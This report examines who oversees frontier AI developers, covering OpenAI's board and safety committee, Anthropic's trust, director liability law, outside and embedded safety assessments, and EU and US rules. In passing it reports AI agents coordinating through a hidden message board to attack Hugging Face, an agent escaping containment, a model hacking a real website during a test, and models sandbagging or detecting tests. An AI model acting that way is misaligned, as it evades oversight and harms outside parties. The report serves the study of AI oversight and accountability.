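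Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen is more critical. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The lack of a known veto doesn't prove this. If managers expect the committee to reject a model, they'll fix it before presenting it, and the committee will never need its veto. But a committee that approves everything would also have no known vetoes. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often the committee asked for more tests or attached conditions to a release, which wouldn't reveal anything about the models.

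### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit legally controlled the whole company and owed no duty to its investors. On 17 November 2023, four of them used the board's strongest power and removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave almost no details.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal had put that deal in doubt. Five days after removing him, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

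On one reading, the episode shows that a board's formal power has little effect when the staff and the main investor both oppose it. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not make anyone work for his successor. An AI company's value is mostly in its researchers and its access to computing power, and the company could have lost both. If the directors had held firm, the same people would probably have built the same models at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them.

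On the other reading, the directors lost because they handled the removal badly. They had no permanent successor ready, hadn't prepared Microsoft, and asked hundreds of people to accept the decision without giving reasons. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the dispute, but the staff didn't hear that argument when it could have affected the outcome.

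I think most observers would agree that the second reading explains more about the speed of the collapse. The first explains why even a well-run dismissal would have been risky.

 

Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so it gives staff less reason to leave, and they might even support it. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that a board with a clear safety reason would have more staff support now than in 2023.

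The formal rules have changed too, some in the board's favor and some against it. Zeff's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* reported that in December 2023 OpenAI published guidelines confirming that the board could overrule Altman's decisions. But the crisis also set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Under the new structure, shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, a formal power investors lacked in 2023, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

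That power is hard to use for now. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares in October 2025, so if it voted against a removal, the holders of roughly 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. If new share issues cut its stake to 15%, that figure would fall to about 78%.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, lets people outside the company choose some of its directors. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that at first let it elect one of five directors, and was to let it elect three as the company passed certain dates and funding milestones. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder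 of Netflix. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, since it appoints every director of the company and its committee can halt a release. But when OpenAI restructured, the Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members, with one exception. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the directors they choose, so they can more easily judge whether those directors are doing their job. However, they can't halt a release themselves, and choosing directors is a slow way to influence an urgent decision.

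The Trust also depends on the shareholders' tolerance. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, sufficiently large majorities of shareholders, whose size it doesn't specify, can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this power as a failsafe for an experimental structure, which is reasonable, but it also means the Trust might not survive if it seriously angered investors. The clearest test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop dangerous training. The public doesn't know whether the Trust accepted the change or failed to prevent it.

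### Ordinary boards and share listings

No comparable body oversees Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratories. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Meta's board is similarly removed from AI development, and the company's chief executive controls most of the votes that elect its directors.

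| Company | Who chooses the directors | Can a body separate from management stop a model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints them all; two-thirds of shareholders can remove some | Yes, for releases; less clear for training | Mostly the same people on both boards |
| Anthropic | The Trust can choose a majority, shareholders the rest | Only the board, through directors the Trust has chosen | Large shareholder majorities can change the Trust |
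| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold about half the votes | Only Alphabet's board | AI is one of many risks the board oversees |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes | Only Meta's board | The chief executive can replace the directors |

An ordinary board, such as Alphabet's or Meta's, has some advantages. Both companies have been publicly listed for many years, have established audit committees and internal auditors, and earn enough from advertising to survive a delayed model. Their boards could therefore be strict about loss-of-control risk, although nothing in their structure requires it.

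OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Going public would subject it to stricter disclosure rules, and investors could sue if it misled them about a serious incident. Stock exchanges also usually require a majority of independent directors. They exempt some companies with a controlling owner, possibly including OpenAI, but OpenAI's agreement with California requires an independent majority anyway. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the company's board decides which directors count as independent.

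The daily share price would put new pressure on directors. If they stopped a release, they would see the price fall within minutes, while the benefit, an accident that didn't happen, would never appear in it. The agreements with the attorneys general would survive a listing, and the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions would give them a good legal answer to angry shareholders, though the shareholders would still be angry.

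### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to oversee their company's main risks. The duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, and a later ruling set out two ways to breach it. Directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they had such a system but consciously ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, so a director who tried but did the job poorly isn't liable.

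For two decades shareholders rarely got far with these claims. *Marchand v. Barnhill* made them more credible in 2019. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

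Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of aircraft safety. The directors allegedly had no committee responsible for it and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. They settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, because shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to seek compensation separately.

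Keeping a model under control is about as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. After a serious incident, directors would want to be able to produce:

1. A committee whose written duties include loss of control during training and internal use.
2. Minutes showing that it discussed the subject regularly, and not only before launches.
3. A rule requiring managers to report certain events, such as a model escaping its test environment, within a fixed time.
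4. A way for staff to reach directors without going through their managers.
5. A record of what the directors did after each warning.

Board minutes matter more now because, since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited shareholders to formal board documents when they request company records before suing.

OpenAI's directors could easily show that a committee exists, but it is less clear whether the right information reached it. Even the leaders handling the incident on 5 July 2026 didn't know about the agents' message board, so the committee probably didn't either. That would be embarrassing but wouldn't amount to bad faith. The directors were more exposed after July, because they then knew that containment could fail, and another agent escaped in September. But OpenAI had rebuilt much of its monitoring in between, which would probably be a sufficient defence.

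Courts can be forgiving of boards that neglect a risk. After hackers breached the software company SolarWinds in 2020, shareholders alleged that its full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack. A Delaware judge still dismissed their claim in 2022, partly because the directors hadn't let the company break any law. A similar claim might do better against the directors of an AI developer, because AI developers now have legal duties that SolarWinds lacked, including California's rules on safety frameworks. But courts mostly enforce the duty of oversight against inattentive boards. A committee that meets on schedule and receives reassuring slides would usually satisfy it.

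### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately work for its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. This protects them legally if they delay a profitable model, but it doesn't require them to delay it, because courts accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably choose.

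Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can enforce the balance, but members of the public can't, however badly a model might harm them. At the valuation of about $500 billion implied by the Foundation's stake in October 2025, 2% was worth about $10 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a listing would let a small fund bring a case, whether it was concerned about safety or profits.

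OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is stronger because it doesn't let directors weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation's directors fail to use their powers for the mission, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorneys general represent the public, but they have small staffs and many other charities to supervise.

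It is hard to decide what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model clearly does, but buying ten times as much computing power or promising investors a launch date could raise the risk just as much, and directors would probably treat those as business decisions. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

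### Part-time directors and possible remedies

OpenAI's committee receives its safety briefings from company leaders, whose decisions it reviews. It also has regular contact with safety staff, and before his dismissal Mikita Balesni had talked to board members about limits on models that people can't monitor, according to Korbak and colleagues. Such contacts are valuable because they bypass the leaders' briefings, but they are easily lost if staff come to think talking to directors is dangerous.

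Boards may also meet too rarely to respond in time. Only 23 days passed between the security alert of 27 June and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a board that met quarterly would quite likely have missed the whole episode. Meeting more often would help a little, but requiring the company to send directors every highest-priority alert that isn't resolved within a day would help more.

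Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors can't realistically oversee thousands of people working on fast-changing technology, and recommends full-time staff and outside experts for the committee. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any such permanent staff. California's agreement entitles the Foundation to use the company's research, models and employees free of charge where it reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore borrow engineers from the company. But they would later return to the managers whose work they had criticised, so a few permanent Foundation employees would be better. Five or six people who could read transcripts and rerun important tests might be enough to check the company's evidence, though recruiting them would be harder than funding their salaries.

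Having different directors on the Foundation's and the company's boards would also help, because it would provide a second opinion. Most of the Foundation's directors sat on both boards when OpenAI restructured. California's agreement requires such directors to take annual training on their different duties, which can remind them which role they are in but can't provide that second opinion. The Foundation also has a financial reason to prefer speed, because it receives more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee. The effect on any one release is probably small, since a one-month delay hardly matters over 15 years and a disaster would cost the Foundation far more.

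The easiest remedy is a written record. Not For Private Gain recommends that the attorneys general require the committee to document its reasons for important decisions, such as whether to allow a release. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet apply that standard to his own committee, but the attorneys general, at least, could do so if they had a dated record to inspect.

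## What can outside assessors find out?

Outside assessors can usually establish how a particular model behaved in the tests they ran. They have much more trouble finding out what the developer's other models were doing at the time, or what its staff had noticed but not passed on. Both mattered in the Hugging Face attack. How much assessors can find out depends mainly on what the company lets them see.

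| Check | What the assessor sees | What it can confirm about loss of control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rating | Published documents and answers to a questionnaire | Whether the company has a written rule | Whether staff follow the rule |
| Test of a finished model | The model, sometimes with earlier versions and its written reasoning | That a model can deceive or sabotage, if it does so in the test | How other models behave inside the company, and how this one behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
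| Review of a risk report | The company's argument and some private evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the company left out evidence that points the other way |
| Embedded assessment | Some internal models, records, monitoring systems and staff | Whether safeguards worked in the runs that the assessor examined | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |

### Ratings from public documents

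The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, partly on their answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI wrote in its answers that METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes, among others, had tested its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It said assessors had received early versions as well as the one it meant to release. Readers can learn from this that outside tests took place, but they must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how thorough the tests were.

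The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores only how open OpenAI is. For example, CRFM judged OpenAI's disclosure of how it acquired its training data to be unclear. Because this type of index rewards openness, a developer that admitted to running agents without monitoring might score rather well.

Ratings are still useful because they don't require a company's permission, so they can cover companies that don't give assessors access. They are also good for finding gaps. For example, OpenAI's public documents don't name who is responsible for preventing loss of control.

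### Tests of a finished model

Outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors usually work on early versions of a model and, where needed, on versions with fewer safeguards. Some also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what it can do.

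These tests are better at proving danger than safety. If a model sabotages its overseers during a test, the developer can no longer claim that it never would. A clean result is much weaker evidence, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures (for example, whether monitors cover everything the agents do) as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and Apollo's work with OpenAI has found that this affects their behaviour.

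Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. OpenAI published the document accompanying that model on 9 July 2026, the second day of the week in which its agents organised the attack on Hugging Face. However good Apollo's tests were, they covered a model that OpenAI was about to sell, not the research model behind most of the attack.

Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfigured test left models connected to the internet. One of them broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. The security firm Irregular later investigated the test.

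### Reviews of a company's risk report

In its regular risk reports, Anthropic argues that the remaining danger from its models is acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a negative answer. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including the results of its own tests.

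This distinction doesn't matter if we consider only the February models. But Anthropic will have to make a similar argument about stronger models, and by then there may be no reassuring outside evidence to make up for the argument's weaknesses.

The company also chooses what goes into the review. Much of the February argument relied on private tests and surveys, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep them out of the report. METR (2026) had better access to another report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it read without redactions. It found the evidence clearly presented for the most part.

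Outside reviewers sometimes change what a company does. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its staff trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise the method. It changed the final procedure in response and explained why it rejected some of their advice.

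METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further than a review because the participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases, which suits a risk that arises mostly before release.

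### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, now works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies.

- **AAL-1** was the best practice anywhere in January 2026. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system.
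- **AAL-2** requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risk across the whole company.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet technically or organisationally possible. At the top level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and, soon, the second level for those closest to the state of the art. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies followed the advice. The paper should be read with some care for that reason, though it is hard to find people who understand this subject and have no stake in it.

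Public ratings don't count as audits on this scale, because the raters see no private information. Tests of finished models and METR's reviews of risk reports belong at about AAL-1. The embedded assessments that began this autumn have some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but they probably don't reach that level because each examines a narrow question.

An auditor who relies on a company's statements can be misled even when the company is honest. The OpenAI leaders who handled the incident of 5 July 2026 didn't know about the agents' message board, so if an auditor had asked them whether agents could communicate with one another, they might have said no and believed it.

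Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors could periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, while automated checks would monitor software settings that change every day. Auditors would also look again after a serious incident or a major release.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the assessors' scopes of work.

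| Assessor | Question | People, time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity reveal about problems in training? | Specialists in interpreting models, using Goodfire's own software |
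| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records; a separate study of the monitors is planned |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one internal one |

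Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer, that models don't do so even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends examining definite claims because an assessor can try to prove them false. One transcript of an attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. Confirming that claim is far harder and depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind them.

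Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly what limited Apollo's work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from Apollo's two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

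Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff work on OpenAI's premises and devices, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can request more access, which OpenAI may decline. Transluce will report what access it requested and received. It takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, but it can also go directly to the committee.

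OpenAI does not let Transluce publish results about internal-only models, which is an awkward restriction after the Hugging Face attack. But the committee receives the complete findings, which at least gives OpenAI's part-time directors a source of evidence that management hasn't edited.

### What the critics say

In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the actual programme gives them less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak with, and if anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of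 the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible assessors. He still regards it as a retreat, because the company presented it as fulfilling the commitments in the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and seek an official statement about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims.

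That answer is convincing about the models but weak about the staff. An assessor with every transcript could have found the agents' message board before the July attack, but would have needed to read employees' messages or talk to them to learn that they already knew about it. An approved list also makes it risky for employees to volunteer anything, since those who aren't on it can't raise a concern with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI finding out. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say colleagues are already afraid to speak.

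Companies have decent reasons not to show outsiders every message. Slack messages contain personal matters and customers' secrets, and each additional reader could leak them. As a compromise, companies could let assessors request all messages about a particular incident.

The programme is also shorter than some researchers wanted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that developers cover three subjects from the start: monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's assessors cover monitoring and alignment, but none focuses mainly on agents' permissions, although poor isolation of agents was half of the problem in July. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment.

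### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did. The best evidence of what outsiders can learn at Anthropic comes from a study METR had already begun, which investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. That speed-up is the feedback loop at the centre of Paul Christiano's argument about loss of control.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

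The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

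The figure depends considerably on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

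Readers also have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

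The study nevertheless found things that no public rating could have. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the released models alone could be consistent with one sudden jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but the scores of unreleased models ruled that out. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

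METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had.

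The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold at about that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took no part in the study, explains the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it already has.

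In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic decides whether that threshold has been met, and if METR disagrees, it can only say so publicly.

Anthropic showed METR a lot about the company, including forecasts for a future model, while OpenAI's assessors have closer access to the models and their training records. A full assessment of loss of control would need both kinds of access. It would also need more people, because two and a half assessors are few for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

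### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science department. Both test models before release, as OpenAI confirmed in its answers about o3, so they have the same difficulty as private assessors in seeing how companies use models internally. But they can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and hacking, which a nonprofit can't easily obtain.

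Neither institute began with a legal right to demand access to a model. The American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the British one was set up as a research body, not a regulator. Under these arrangements, a government tester that gets a bad result can warn the company and its own ministers but can't block the release. The company probably takes such a warning more seriously than one from a nonprofit, because the same government buys AI and can write laws about it.

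Voluntary access also puts the tester in a weak bargaining position, since a company that dislikes the questions can share less next time. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described government evaluations as broken and reported that the American centre was about to get a new director.

### Who pays, chooses and publishes

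The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) predicts that outside assessment will improve on internal review by reducing conflicts of interest and bringing in a wider range of perspectives and expertise. Current arrangements achieve each only in part.

The most familiar conflict of interest arises when a company pays its own assessors. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the result. But an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to please the company. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI avoided this by taking no fee, but unpaid work depends on donors and keeps teams small. Brundage and colleagues say other ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently. One possibility is a fund that every developer contributes to and none controls.

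Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make models safer and still give people outside OpenAI little assurance.

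The developer also chooses the assessor, which probably matters more than the fee. OpenAI selected the four organisations, agreed the scope with each and can decide whether to invite them back. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most lenient auditor. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the accounting firms that audit listed American companies. Several bills would make audits compulsory, which would at least stop a developer from ending them when they became uncomfortable for it.

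The rules on publication have improved most. The contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the terms themselves as confidential. A year later, Apollo and Transluce could describe their terms in public and disclose when redactions had affected their conclusions. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but for a finding about management it mainly gives the company time to prepare an answer.

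Career ties between assessors and developers are the hardest part to fix, because so few people can do this work. Christiano has gone from OpenAI to government testing and back to OpenAI's safety committee, and METR grew out of a research centre that he founded. Such ties can matter even when everyone behaves well, because people are slower to suspect colleagues they know and respect. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues would apply cooling-off periods both to assessors who join a developer and to developers' staff who become assessors. A long cooling-off period would keep out some of the people best able to spot a weak test, so it makes most sense for those who would assess their own former team.

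## What does the law require, and what can regulators order?

The laws now in force mostly require frontier developers to write their own safety rules and follow them. Only the European Union can order a company to take a model off the market, and so far it has only asked questions. The table compares the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. New York has since amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely.

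| | EU AI Act with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Must the company make someone responsible? | Yes under the Code, which sets out four roles | It must describe its internal governance, but the law sets no roles | Much as in California |
| Must outsiders check? | Under the Code, usually, before a new model goes on sale | No, but the company must describe its approach to outside assessment | Much as in California |
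| Can the state order a change or a stop? | Yes, up to withdrawal or recall | No | No |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A developer with yearly sales of €30 billion could owe the EU up to €900 million in fines, while California's maximum penalty for one violation is about equal to that developer's sales in 15 minutes.

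### The four roles in the EU Code

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission counts loss of control among them, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Act, each company decides how to organise this work, and following the Code of Practice is one accepted way. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, that its own approach is adequate.

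The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Commitment 8 of that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, comes closer than any other rule in force to answering who is responsible. Signatories have to assign four jobs:

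- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risks.
- Ownership: executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, manage that risk and the response to serious incidents. They pass parts of the job down to the managers of particular research areas or products.
- Support and monitoring: at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners, checks on them and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that may produce the risk.
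- Assurance: someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the whole arrangement is adequate, with help from outside checkers where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The Code makes the head of research the risk owner, much as Brockman's argument for integration implies, but it also requires a colleague of similar rank who isn't responsible for launching models. Even a good safety team can't fill that second role if it reports to the head of research.

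The company must give each person assigned a responsibility enough staff, money, information and computing power for the size of the risk, and its top management must oversee this. NASA's safety offices would not have met this requirement, because the shuttle programme decided how much of their work to buy.

The last part of the Commitment concerns risk culture. The Code gives examples of good signs: staff can challenge decisions, they say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and the company doesn't punish people who report a risk to the authorities. A regulator could reasonably ask to see the survey results, though it would have trouble fining a company over them.

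Commitment 8 has two weaknesses. The detailed assignments describe only one way to satisfy it, so a company can choose another that suits its structure and defend that choice. And none of the four roles includes the right to stop a model. The Code lets a signatory proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't specify who decides whether they are. A company could therefore fill all four roles, including a chief risk officer, and still let its chief executive overrule every objection.

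### A company that has just split up its safety team

Suppose a company that has signed the Code has 60 safety staff under a vice-president for safety. In March it moves 40 of them into research teams, 15 into security and 5 into the legal department, and the vice-president leaves. In April the AI Office asks the company who is responsible for preventing loss of control.

1. Oversight looks unaffected, because the board committee still exists. But the vice-president used to brief it, so the committee needs a new source of information that doesn't come only from research.
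2. Ownership may even have improved. The head of research now has 40 people who can fix problems during training, and each research manager can own the risk in one area. The company still has to decide who owns incidents that start in research and spread through the security team's systems.
3. Support and monitoring has probably failed. The people who assess the risk now work for the person who creates it, and no executive outside research and product has the job of checking them. Appointing a chief risk officer would fix this only if that officer could get at the transcripts and had staff able to read them.
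4. Assurance depends on whether the company has internal auditors. If it relied on the old team to check everyone else's work, nobody is doing that now.
5. The company has to compare resources before and after. If the old team had 2% of the company's computing power and the 40 researchers now have to ask their managers for it, the company should expect a difficult conversation with Brussels.

A signatory's safety framework must also describe how the company allocates responsibility. The company must keep that description up to date, record each change and the reason for it in a changelog, and give the AI Office the new version. It only has to publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore know who at OpenAI is responsible for preventing loss of control even though the public doesn't.

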